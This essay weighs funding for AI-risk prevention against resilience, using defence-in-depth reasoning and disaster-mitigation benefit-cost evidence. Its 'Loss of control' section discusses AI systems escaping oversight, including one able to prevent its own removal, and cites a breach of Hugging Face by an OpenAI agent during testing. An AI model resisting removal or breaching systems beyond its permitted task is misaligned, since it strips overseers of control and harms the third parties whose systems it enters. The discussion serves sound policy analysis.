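The speed of progress matters as much as the gap. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, draws on eleven weeks its staff spent studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI's own help for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times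 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the doubling is real and open models keep up, defenders with a four-month buffer would have to prepare in that time for what used to be eight months of progress. Open models seem to be improving faster than closed ones on one measure. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

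### Whether defences can be ready in time

This is good evidence that control by a few companies, or by one country, will last months rather than years. The same short gap is also a problem for resilience because it limits the time for building defences. Toner accepts this, writing that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances".

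One of Toner's examples is the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens. She judged in 2025 that it had opened, because OpenAI had said its Deep Research system was close to providing such help. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which CAISI rates as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a later and stronger system than Deep Research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks it received that could serve both medicine and weapons. So the buffer probably lasted less than a year and a half, and much of what the new resilience money will pay for does not exist yet.

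Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory creates a further difficulty for them. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to absorb new technology. Factories, for example, needed nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power. A hospital overhauling its computer security has to go through the same slow process, but Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an attacker can skip it. Their account therefore implies that attackers can use AI sooner than many defenders can adapt to it.

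They answer that defenders have advantages too. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed human experts for years. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. After early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, the software industry responded with automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers.

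This is evidence that resilience can work, but it has two limits. First, software companies can fix a browser once and send the repair to everyone, which is much faster than persuading thousands of water companies and clinics to act one by one. Resilience should therefore work best where a few suppliers can protect many users. Second, the industry learned from attacks it survived. Kapoor and Narayanan say the change was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. In Bernardi and colleagues' examples of successful adaptation, road safety and smoking in Britain, progress also came after years of deaths, and governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known. Learning this way is tolerable when each accident is small, but it would be disastrous with an engineered pandemic.

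Governments are also a weak point, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their own case for resilience. Blocking a model takes one decision by a president, while resilience takes new laws and money, cooperation between agencies, warning systems, and help for thousands of local organisations. They write that the US government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks" and call its record on resilience so far underwhelming. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes infighting in Washington as slowing the preparations.

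Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. They may be right, but a funder has to work with governments as they are. A plan that needs many governments to become competent within a few months is not obviously safer than one that needs two governments to agree on a ban.

A resilience measure that arrives a year late still protects people from then on, whereas a control on a capability does little once the capability has spread. Resilience also helps against dangers unrelated to AI, such as natural epidemics and ordinary criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on these benefits. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to count, so they favour policies that help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and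 more technical experts in government. This is a good reason to fund some resilience, but it's still unclear whether the next $10 million would save more lives if spent on resilience or on prevention.

### Accidents as a running cost

Limiting access to AI cannot prevent harm caused by well-meaning people who are allowed to use it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, concentrates on these cases. Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". In a system with many interacting parts, such as a power plant, two small failures can combine in a way that no designer foresaw. If there is also no slack between the parts, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow concluded that such systems will have some accidents regardless of their safety devices. Companies are now adding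 fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems of this kind, so Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal too.

Countries should therefore aim for the largest net benefit from AI, meaning the benefits minus the damage, and building advanced AI first does not guarantee that. Jackson describes a country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival but suffers 5% less damage each year, and shows that the later adopter can end up ahead. The 5% is hypothetical and Jackson puts no numbers on the benefits, but a simple example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose AI brings each country 100 a year in benefits, and the second country starts three years after the first.

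| Yearly damage to the first country | First country's net benefit | Second country's net benefit | When the second country's running total moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 543 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 10 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | From the start |

A small advantage in resilience decides the race only if the damage is nearly as large as the benefit, or larger. Jackson says that incidents so far have done fairly little damage, mostly to the people who caused them, which puts the world near the top row. In that row, starting three years earlier matters far more than being 5% more resilient. The argument is best read as a case for insuring against AI accidents becoming much worse, which is partly how Jackson describes resilience.

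Jackson's proposals are practical, and many are cheap. Firms could cap how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, give it access only to the systems it needs, and keep a way to stop it. Infrastructure operators could make sure they can still run their systems by hand. Data centre owners could build a way to shut off one customer's AI system without shutting off the others.

Unlike preventing spillover, these measures mainly benefit whoever pays for them, because a firm that limits its own agents protects itself first. This usually makes resilience easier to fund. However, Jackson recalls that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, researchers feared that firms would not invest in security if a careless neighbour's problems could spread to them. AI accidents that spread through shared networks would give firms the same reason not to invest.

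Jackson's paper leaves out approaches that aim only to prevent incidents because it is about what to do when prevention is not enough. Jackson does not mean this as a case against prevention.

### Loss of control

The four positions cover different dangers, and they differ most over AI systems that escape human control. Toner excludes this danger. She argues that people have long experience of adapting to new weapons in the hands of criminals but have never lived with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work. She also thinks some of the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are promising for frontier systems, where there are few developers. Jackson sets aside human extinction and other extreme outcomes but warns that they could still happen.

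Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems to make them better, until nobody can check the results. They propose remedies including limits on automation in high-stakes work, human approval for certain decisions, and powers to remove a harmful AI system from a role, much as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements. These could help while people still have the power to use them, but not against a system that can prevent its own removal.

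Narayanan and Kapoor treat loss of control as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They expect any AI system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and developers to shut down and redesign a system that misbehaves along the way. The breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent fits this view poorly, because it happened during a test, when such faults are supposed to be harmless. They also argue that the defences they recommend against human attackers, such as hardened infrastructure, would work against a misbehaving AI.

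They concede that some measures they favour for resilience, including the open release of models and wide access to AI for defenders, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. They would still pursue those measures, but cautiously and ready to reverse course. Reversing course would not help with models already published, however, because nobody can undo an open release.

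## The case for funding both, and the conditions that set the split

Controls on AI will sometimes fail, and defences will sometimes come too late, so many researchers want to fund both. Funders also need to know how much to put into each. Researchers who study human extinction have worked out how several layers of defence combine, and economists have studied since the 1970s how to divide money between making a loss less likely and making it smaller. Both groups arrive at much the same rule.

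### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three barriers that a danger must pass to wipe out humanity. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, for example because some people live in isolated places or have years of stored food. Their "prevention" is broader than prevention at the source, since it would include screening DNA orders, and their "resilience" is much narrower than the UN's.

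The chance of extinction is then the product of three probabilities: c, that the danger causes a catastrophe; g, that the catastrophe becomes global; and e, that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 1%, the chance of extinction is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Halving any of the three lowers it to one in 4,000. Taking five percentage points off c would also halve it, but taking five points off g would lower it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore tell funders to compare proportional cuts by asking which probability they could halve the most times.

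A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. Astronomers might spot a large asteroid early enough for engineers to deflect it, and governments could secure food supplies in advance. But once the asteroid hit, little could stop the damage from becoming global, so spending on response would achieve almost nothing.

How a harm grows matters for the same reason. An epidemic spreads in many small steps, which gives health workers many chances to interrupt it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think an AI system whose abilities suddenly jumped might do its damage in a few large steps, with little opportunity to act between them.

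Their case for defence in depth, meaning substantial funding for every layer, depends on diminishing returns. Once a funder has bought the cheapest measures in one layer, the next dollar does more in another. They accept that this holds only for fairly large budgets, because a small budget would be spent before it had covered the cheapest measures in a single layer.

The essay *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) extends the formula to any number of layers and treats them as independent. Multiplying is correct even if the layers are not independent, because g and e are defined given that the earlier barriers have failed. But the advice to judge each layer separately requires independence, since money spent on one layer can change another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave these effects out of their calculation but mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research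 on a treatment.

### The chance of a loss and the size of a loss

Extinction either happens or does not, but most harm from AI would vary in size. The standard economic model for such losses, which Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published in 1972, distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. Stronger window locks are self-protection against burglary, and a sprinkler system is self-insurance against fire. Controls on AI systems are self-protection, and most preparedness is self-insurance.

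Courbage, Rey and Treich set out the model mathematically in *Prevention and precaution*. A funder with a fixed budget spends x on lowering the chance of a disaster and y on lowering the damage. The chance p(x) falls as x rises and the loss L(y) falls as y rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. To get the smallest expected annual loss, the funder has to minimise p(x) × L(y).

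Suppose the funder moves one dollar from y to x. The chance of disaster falls by −p′(x), where p′ is the change in the chance per extra dollar (a negative number), and this saves −p′(x) × L(y). The loss from a disaster rises by −L′(y), which costs −L′(y) × p(x). If the saving is larger than the cost, the funder should move another dollar. At the best split the two are equal, and dividing both by p(x) × L(y) gives:

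−p′(x) / p(x) = −L′(y) / L(y)

The left side is the proportion by which one more dollar cuts the chance of disaster, and the right side is the proportion by which it cuts the loss. The next dollar should go wherever it makes the larger proportional cut, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise.

For example, suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion, so the expected annual loss is $200 billion. Suppose also that spending $5 billion a year on prevention would cut the chance by 10%, to 1.8%, while spending the same amount on preparedness would cut the loss from the disaster by 20%, to $8 trillion.

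| Yearly spending | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected annual loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $10 trillion | $200 billion | |
| $5 billion on prevention | 1.8% | $10 trillion | $180 billion | $20 billion |
| $5 billion on preparedness | 2% | $8 trillion | $160 billion | $40 billion |
| $5 billion on each | 1.8% | $8 trillion | $144 billion | $56 billion |

A funder with only $5 billion should choose preparedness. Prevention is still worth funding after that, since it saves another $16 billion for $5 billion. Funding both saves $56 billion, less than the $60 billion sum of their separate savings, because prevention makes it less likely that the preparations will be needed, and preparedness reduces the damage left to prevent.

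Whether it is the best second purchase depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose that successive payments of $5 billion for preparedness cut the remaining loss from a disaster by 20%, 12%, 7% and 4%, while the same payments for prevention cut the remaining chance of a disaster by 10%, 8%, 6% and 4%.

| Payment | Best use | Proportional cut | Expected annual loss afterwards | Saving from this payment |
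|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preparedness | 20% | $160 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | Preparedness | 12% | $141 billion | $19 billion |
| 3 | Prevention | 10% | $127 billion | $14 billion |
| 4 | Prevention | 8% | $117 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 | Preparedness | 7% | $108 billion | $8 billion |
| 6 | Prevention | 6% | $102 billion | $7 billion |
| 7 | Either | 4% | $98 billion | $4 billion |

With these numbers, a budget of $10 billion should all go to preparedness, and a budget of $20 billion or $30 billion should be split evenly between preparedness and prevention. The funder should stop after the sixth payment, because the seventh costs more than it saves. The percentages are invented, and there are few real ones for AI.

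Diminishing returns do not always justify a split. If every $5 billion spent on prevention halved the remaining chance of disaster, the absolute gains would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.5, but each proportional cut would still be 50%. The funder should then spend the whole budget on prevention, unless the same money spent on preparedness would cut the loss by more than half. Eradication is an extreme case. The last step in eliminating smallpox removed all remaining natural infection, a proportional cut of 100%. A funder close to eliminating a source of risk should usually do so before spending on anything else.

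Expected loss also doesn't account for most people's willingness to pay extra to avoid ruin. Courbage and colleagues report that, in the basic model, greater risk aversion always raises spending on reducing the size of a loss but does not always raise spending on reducing its probability. If prevention fails, a country suffers the full loss on top of what it spent. The difference matters less for rare disasters, because risk aversion tends to raise both kinds of spending when the probability is close to zero. It can also disappear when nobody knows whether the preparations will work, since a cautious funder may not want to face a disaster after spending money on defences that failed.

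### How organisations get the balance wrong

Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the model to whole countries, which usually cannot buy insurance against war or epidemics. In their example, an island suffers the same loss in every flood. Floods come every other year without dikes, every 6 years with dikes 6 feet tall, and every 11 years with dikes 15 feet tall. The islanders can also store food in dry years to eat in the flood year. Prevention makes this preparation easier because they can spread their saving over more dry years. To have 100 pounds ready, they must set aside 100 pounds in each dry year without dikes, 20 pounds with the lower dikes, and 10 pounds with the higher ones.

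This works for supplies that people use up only in a disaster. But many preparations cost the same however rare the disaster is. A government has to replace its vaccines every five years if they expire after that long. It also has to pay the staff of a disease surveillance network, even in years without an outbreak.

Ihori and McGuire then suppose that one agency builds the dikes, another stores the food, and the two do not coordinate. If the second agency stores enough to make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one, the first sees no benefit in having fewer floods. It overlooks what fewer floods would save on storage and stops building dikes. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard. Moral hazard usually means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss, but here the country bears its own loss. They conclude that governments give too much attention to measures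 that resemble insurance and too little to lowering the chance of disaster.

The extreme result requires a stockpile that makes up for the whole loss, which is impossible in a pandemic that kills people. Realistically, the dike agency would probably build too little rather than nothing. The warning applies more to job losses, because money can replace lost income. A government with a generous compensation scheme might stop asking whether it could have avoided the losses.

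Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees the opposite imbalance in AI companies. Their safety policies concentrate on testing models for dangerous abilities, setting conditions for release and restricting use, and include little on how developers, regulators and infrastructure operators would work together if these measures failed. Mengesha agrees that prevention still matters most for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. But Mengesha thinks additional effort may achieve most by building the capacity to respond, including a registry of organisations' response plans.

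Companies have a reason to neglect that capacity, because a firm that pays for it bears the full cost while the benefits go to everyone. However, Mengesha does not estimate how much either kind of spending would achieve. The neglect suggests that cheap measures are still available, but it does not show that they would work.

Ihori and McGuire may be right about governments, and Mengesha about AI companies. Governments pay for much of the damage after a disaster, so they have an obvious reason to budget for relief, whereas companies mostly control their own models. A foundation can look at what neither governments nor companies cover.

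### When many people could cause the harm

Mengesha points out that even 99% reliable prevention would probably not contain every failure. How much this matters depends on how many groups could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If controls on the technology stop 90 of the groups, the chance falls to about 10%. If the technology then gets cheaper and the number of groups rises from 10 to 100, the chance returns to about 63%.

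| Number of groups | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Partial control does very little when many groups are trying and one success is enough to cause the harm. If 1,000 groups each have a 1% chance of success, stopping half of them still leaves a chance above 99% that at least one succeeds, a proportional cut of less than 1%. Partial control does more against harms that add up, such as fraud, where stopping half of the fraudsters would prevent about half of the fraud however many there were.

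Preparedness stays more effective than avoidance as more groups become able to start an outbreak. Masks that halve the deaths in an outbreak would do so no matter how many groups could have started it, although frequent outbreaks would use up the stockpile. Avoidance can also keep working if a few suppliers serve everyone. If DNA companies blocked nine out of ten attempts to buy dangerous sequences, each group's chance of starting an outbreak would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and 100 groups would pose no more risk than 10 would without the screening.

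Controls are also harder to agree on when many parties are involved. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show that when insured people can suffer from each other's risks and cannot coordinate, each spends too little on lowering the chance of a loss. Uncertainty about the danger makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, although they would have preferred to cooperate.

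Ihori and McGuire find that allied countries also tend to let each other pay. One country may fund both prevention and preparedness while its ally funds neither. Or each may fund one, which leaves both better off than they would be alone. In their example, the United States mainly lowers the chance of an attack on Japan, and Japan's own forces limit the damage if one comes. AI could produce a similar division, because only a few countries have leading developers to regulate, while any country can improve its own hospitals and water systems.

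### When prevention gives preparedness time to work

In the $10 trillion example, prevention and preparedness each made the other less valuable. They can also make each other more valuable if prevention delays a danger while people build defences. The best recent case concerns the cryptography that protects the internet.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of that cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also imposed restrictions at the source, tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks.

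Meanwhile, users could prepare by moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The new US standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027 and plan to finish their critical systems sooner.

Secrecy was useful because a replacement already existed. The cryptographer Matthew Green had argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose switching takes 18 months and attackers would learn the methods in 6. If users switched at a steady rate, a third would be protected in time. Another 12 months of secrecy would let everyone finish, but if nobody was switching, it would only postpone the damage.

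Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes how the company's researchers used AI to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, so publishing them helped designers without putting users at risk.

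Secrecy may not last long, because two companies found the December weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Some of the damage may already be permanent, since switching to quantum-resistant encryption later cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The agency added that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

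The benefit also depends on organisations that move more slowly than AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. One useful preparation is crypto-agility, the ability to replace any cryptographic algorithm quickly, because it does not require guessing which algorithm will fail next. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes it as the real measure of readiness.

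Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI note that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Safeguards that stop AI models from attacking cryptography could slow that testing unless trusted researchers can bypass them.

### Losses that nobody can repair

The rule of comparing proportional cuts fails if a loss is infinite. A 1% chance and a 2% chance of an infinite loss have the same expected value, so halving the chance would appear to achieve nothing. Giving a permanent loss a very large but finite value is more useful.

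Suppose that one disaster in ten causes a permanent loss, which the funder values at $1,000 trillion, and the other nine still cost $10 trillion each. With a 2% yearly chance of disaster, the expected annual loss is now $2.18 trillion, of which $2 trillion comes from permanent losses. Prevention that cuts the chance of disaster by 10% saves $218 billion a year. Preparedness that cuts only the repairable losses by 20% saves $36 billion, so prevention now saves about six times as much.

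But preparations might also keep some disasters from becoming permanent. If they lowered the share of disasters that become permanent from 10% to 8%, as well as cutting the repairable losses, they would save $433 billion and again do better than prevention. It therefore matters a great deal whether preparedness can affect the worst cases, and this depends on the danger. Preparations would do little against an AI system that could prevent its own removal. They have a better chance against a pandemic, since protected and self-sufficient communities could survive even if most others did not.

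The evidence on such extreme cases is thin. The review *Extinction of the human species* finds far more uncertainty about human-made threats than about natural ones, and concludes that it is unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios but nowhere is resilient to all of them. Even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation.

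Uncertainty makes reversible choices more valuable. Courbage and colleagues use "precaution" for prudent, temporary measures against a risk that is not yet well understood. A developer cannot take back published model weights, so this reasoning favours delaying their release, provided that someone uses the time to learn more about the danger.

### Conditions that favour preparedness

The next dollar should go to preparedness when it would cut the loss by a larger percentage than the same dollar would cut the chance. This is more likely under the following conditions:

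- Many people could cause the harm, their number is growing, and a single success would be enough.
- Funders have already paid for the cheapest controls at the source, while cheap preparations remain.
- The harm grows in steps, as an epidemic does, so people have time to act.
- People can repair most of the damage, or preparations make permanent damage less likely.
- The same preparations work against other dangers, such as ordinary influenza.
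- Restrictions at the source will hold for long enough to finish the preparations.
- The funder has little influence over the source, for example because the leading AI developers are all in other countries.

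## What the returns on disaster preparedness show

Economists have few estimates of how much spending on prevention or preparedness reduces harm from AI. They have estimated the returns on such spending for floods, storms and earthquakes for decades, and Congress has required these estimates for American flood-control projects since 1936. Campaigners say that a dollar spent before a disaster saves 4, 7, 11, 13 or 15 dollars afterwards, but these ratios measure different things, and the origin of the 7 is unknown.

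### How a benefit-cost ratio is made

Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $10 million that will last 50 years. Each year there is a 1-in-50 chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage, and the barrier would stop all of it. The barrier therefore saves an average of 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, a year. Adding up 50 years of savings gives $50 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 5.

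Economists reduce each future saving by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, because the town could have invested its $10 million elsewhere. At a rate of r, savings of $1 million a year for 50 years are worth $1 million × (1 − (1 + r)^−50) / r today. At 3% that is $25.7 million, a ratio of about 2.6. At 10% it is $9.9 million, a ratio of about 1.0, so the barrier roughly breaks even.

| Discount rate | Ratio if the barrier lasts 50 years | Ratio if it lasts 20 years |
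|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 7% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Cost-Benefit analysis of disaster risk reduction* (Hugenbusch and Neumann, 2016) compared 117 case studies, and the lowest and highest rates in the table are the extremes among them. Most of the studies used rates between 7% and 12%. Rates were usually much lower in Europe and North America than in Asia, Africa and Latin America, so a barrier that easily passes the test in one country could fail it in another.

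Some analysts leave out the probability of the disaster. They compare the damage from a past flood with the cost of a barrier, which assumes that the flood was certain to happen. Mechler (2016), in *Reviewing estimates of the economic efficiency of disaster risk management*, blames this mistake for many inflated benefit-cost ratios, some above 1,000. Mechler's supplement lists a 1998 evaluation of American paper and feed companies that compared their losses in two actual hurricanes and arrived at a ratio of about 100.

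Even a correct ratio is an average over very different outcomes. The town has a 36% chance of no flood in 50 years, in which case the barrier saves nothing. Mechler describes a study of earthquake protection in Colombia in which the benefits had only a 32% chance of exceeding the costs, but a 10% chance of reaching ten times the costs.

### Where the famous ratios come from

The ratio of 4 comes from the Multihazard Mitigation Council's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2005). Congress asked for the study, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for it but did not run it. The council, part of the National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS), studied grants that FEMA made between 1993 and 2003 to reduce damage from floods, high winds and earthquakes. The grants paid for physical projects, such as raising houses above flood level, and for planning, such as assessing risks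 or promoting stronger building codes. The researchers examined 357 of the 5,479 grants and scaled up the results. They estimated that $3.5 billion of spending would avoid $14 billion of losses, in present value, and save more than 220 lives over about 50 years.

These figures are forecasts, based mostly on computer models of the damage that future disasters would do with and without each project. The council says that it chose cautious assumptions, and it found in eight communities that the grants often led to further local spending, which the ratio leaves out. But federal rules already required a cost-benefit analysis for each project, which should have kept out the weakest. The ratio of 4 is therefore an average for projects that officials had reason to think were worth their cost, and the best project they turned down would probably have returned less.

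The council also calculated that each federal dollar saved the US Treasury about $3.65, through lower relief spending and higher tax revenue. This overlaps with the $4, so adding the two would count some savings twice.

The ratio of 11 comes from a larger, later NIBS study, *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2019), and is for adopting up-to-date building codes. Federal grants returned 6, and strengthening existing private buildings returned 4. Codes do well because they add only about 1% to the cost of construction, according to NIBS. A ratio of 11 therefore means savings of about 11% of what the building cost. Strengthening a building after it is finished is much more expensive. The International Code Council, which writes the codes, helped fund earlier editions of the study, although federal agencies also paid for the work.

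The rise in the estimate for federal grants from 4 to 6 does not show that the grants improved. The later estimate covers 23 years of grants, and FMLink's *Learn the value in terms of property costs and lives saved* notes that it does not directly replace the earlier one.

The World Bank's *$4.2 Trillion Can Be Saved by Investing in More Resilient Infrastructure* (2019) also reports a ratio of 4, for low- and middle-income countries, based on scenarios for the future. In the middle scenario, the ratio falls to about 2 if the climate stays as it is, according to ENR's *Resilient Infrastructure Could Save $4.2 Trillion*.

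The ratio of 7 has no traceable origin. Hugenbusch and Neumann found that the UN's humanitarian office, Oxfam and others attributed it to the World Bank, which has since distanced itself from the figure.

### The estimate of 15 to 1

The ratio of 15 comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. Unlike the American building studies, theirs used damage that had actually occurred, in more than 3,000 US counties. They tested whether counties that received more federal preparedness money over two presidential terms suffered less damage in the next term, controlling for lasting differences between counties and nationwide changes over time.

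Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more preparedness spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so 0.105% of it was $49.4 million. That works out to $7.37 saved per dollar within a single term. To include later terms, they assumed 4% interest and 6% yearly depreciation of whatever the money had built, which together shrink the benefit by a factor of about 1.47 every four years. The shrinking benefits add up to about $15 per dollar spent.

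The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 implied by its standard error, before allowing for any doubt about the interest rate or the wear. Preparedness spending can also look more effective than it is, because governments often spend after a bad disaster, and damage then tends to fall back to normal whatever they do. Healy and Malhotra allowed for this by including earlier damage in the calculation, which cut the estimated effect by about a fifth.

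The study's definition of preparedness is also broader than the UN's. It includes flood-control works by the Army Corps of Engineers, watershed projects and beach protection, as well as training and contingency planning. A separate analysis of spending meant to improve the emergency response, such as training fire crews, found no clear effect on damage. So the 15 to 1 return seems to come mainly from physical works. Training may still save lives, but the study counted only damage to property and crops.

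### Why governments spend so little beforehand

Healy and Malhotra mainly wanted to know what voters reward. They compared the results of five presidential elections with federal disaster spending, which from 1985 to 2004 averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, but they detected no gain from preparedness spending. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not grants for public work such as clearing debris.

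Disasters change people's priorities only briefly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood and hurricane protection as their main concern. The questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain.

A later survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the American public is as interested in preparedness as in relief. Both findings may be right, because people can favour preparedness when a researcher asks about it and still fail to notice, years later, that a flood did less damage than it could have. Governments do invest in some kinds of preparation. Healy and Malhotra point to the expensive and highly visible airport security that followed the attacks of 11 September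 2001.

If politicians underspend on preparedness because voters don't reward it, some good projects are probably still unfunded. A foundation doesn't need votes, so it is well placed to fund the ones the public will never notice.

### What the newest estimates add

PreventionWeb's *Business case for DRR*, a list updated in January 2026, includes an American estimate that $1 of preparedness saves $13. Of this, $6 comes from lower damage and clean-up costs, and $7 from economic losses that the community avoids. The $6 is close to the older American ratios, so the higher total comes mostly from counting more kinds of loss.

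Which losses are counted can matter even more. The estimate that disasters cost $2.3 trillion a year includes knock-on effects and damage to ecosystems, while UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2025* puts the direct cost at $180 billion to $200 billion. A measure that prevented 1% of losses would look about twelve times as valuable on the wider count, though the protection would be the same.

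PreventionWeb also lists a return of £35 for every £1 spent on helping communities cope with disruption, assuming a disruption every five years. If disruptions came every 50 years, the return would be nearer £3.50. Other recent estimates are lower than 35 to 1, such as the median return of about 4 to 1 on adapting to climate change.

PreventionWeb's list of statistics includes Healy and Malhotra's figure of $15 in avoided damage and a second entry in which $1 saves "up to" $15 in recovery after a disaster. The second is probably an altered version of the first, but it describes a different kind of saving. PreventionWeb's advice to cite original sources and not to take statistics out of context therefore applies to its own list.

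### What the reviews found

Reviews of these studies mostly find that the benefits of reducing disaster risk exceed the costs. Hugenbusch and Neumann found this in 102 of their 117 cases, and a similar synthesis, *Enhancing efficiency in humanitarian action through reducing risk*, found it in 139 of 157. *On the cost-effectiveness of Nature-based Solutions for reducing disaster risk* (2025) reports that 71% of studies found natural defences, such as restored mangroves, consistently cost-effective, and another 24% found them cost-effective under certain conditions.

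Mechler was stricter and kept only the 39 analyses, out of 52, that took probability into account. Their average ratio was 3.7.

| Hazard | Mechler's average | Number of studies | FEMA grants (2005 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 4.6 | 21 | 5.0 |
| Earthquakes | 3.0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Wind | 2.6 | 7 | 3.9 |
| Drought | 2.2 | 1 | Not covered |
| Landslides and avalanches | 1.5 | 2 | Not covered |
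| All | 3.7 | 39 | 4.0 |

More than half of the studies concern floods, and individual estimates of returns range from nearly 0 to 50. Flood protection tends to have good returns because floods are frequent. A barrier against a yearly flood prevents damage every year, whereas a building reinforced against earthquakes may never go through one.

These collections are not random samples of projects, because an agency is more likely to commission a study of a project it hopes to defend. Hugenbusch and Neumann found that relief organisations and think tanks, which often do the analysis themselves, tend to report higher ratios than university researchers. Their own paper was commissioned by an alliance of German relief organisations. They also found that forecasts made before a project gave higher ratios than evaluations made afterwards. They found no project analysed both ways, so the gap could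 mean that the forecasts are too optimistic or that the later evaluations miss some benefits.

Shreve and Kelman (2014), in *Does Mitigation Save?*, also point out that many studies do not rerun the calculation with different assumptions, check how long the benefits last, allow for climate change, or consider harm the measures might do. They stress that each ratio depends heavily on its context.

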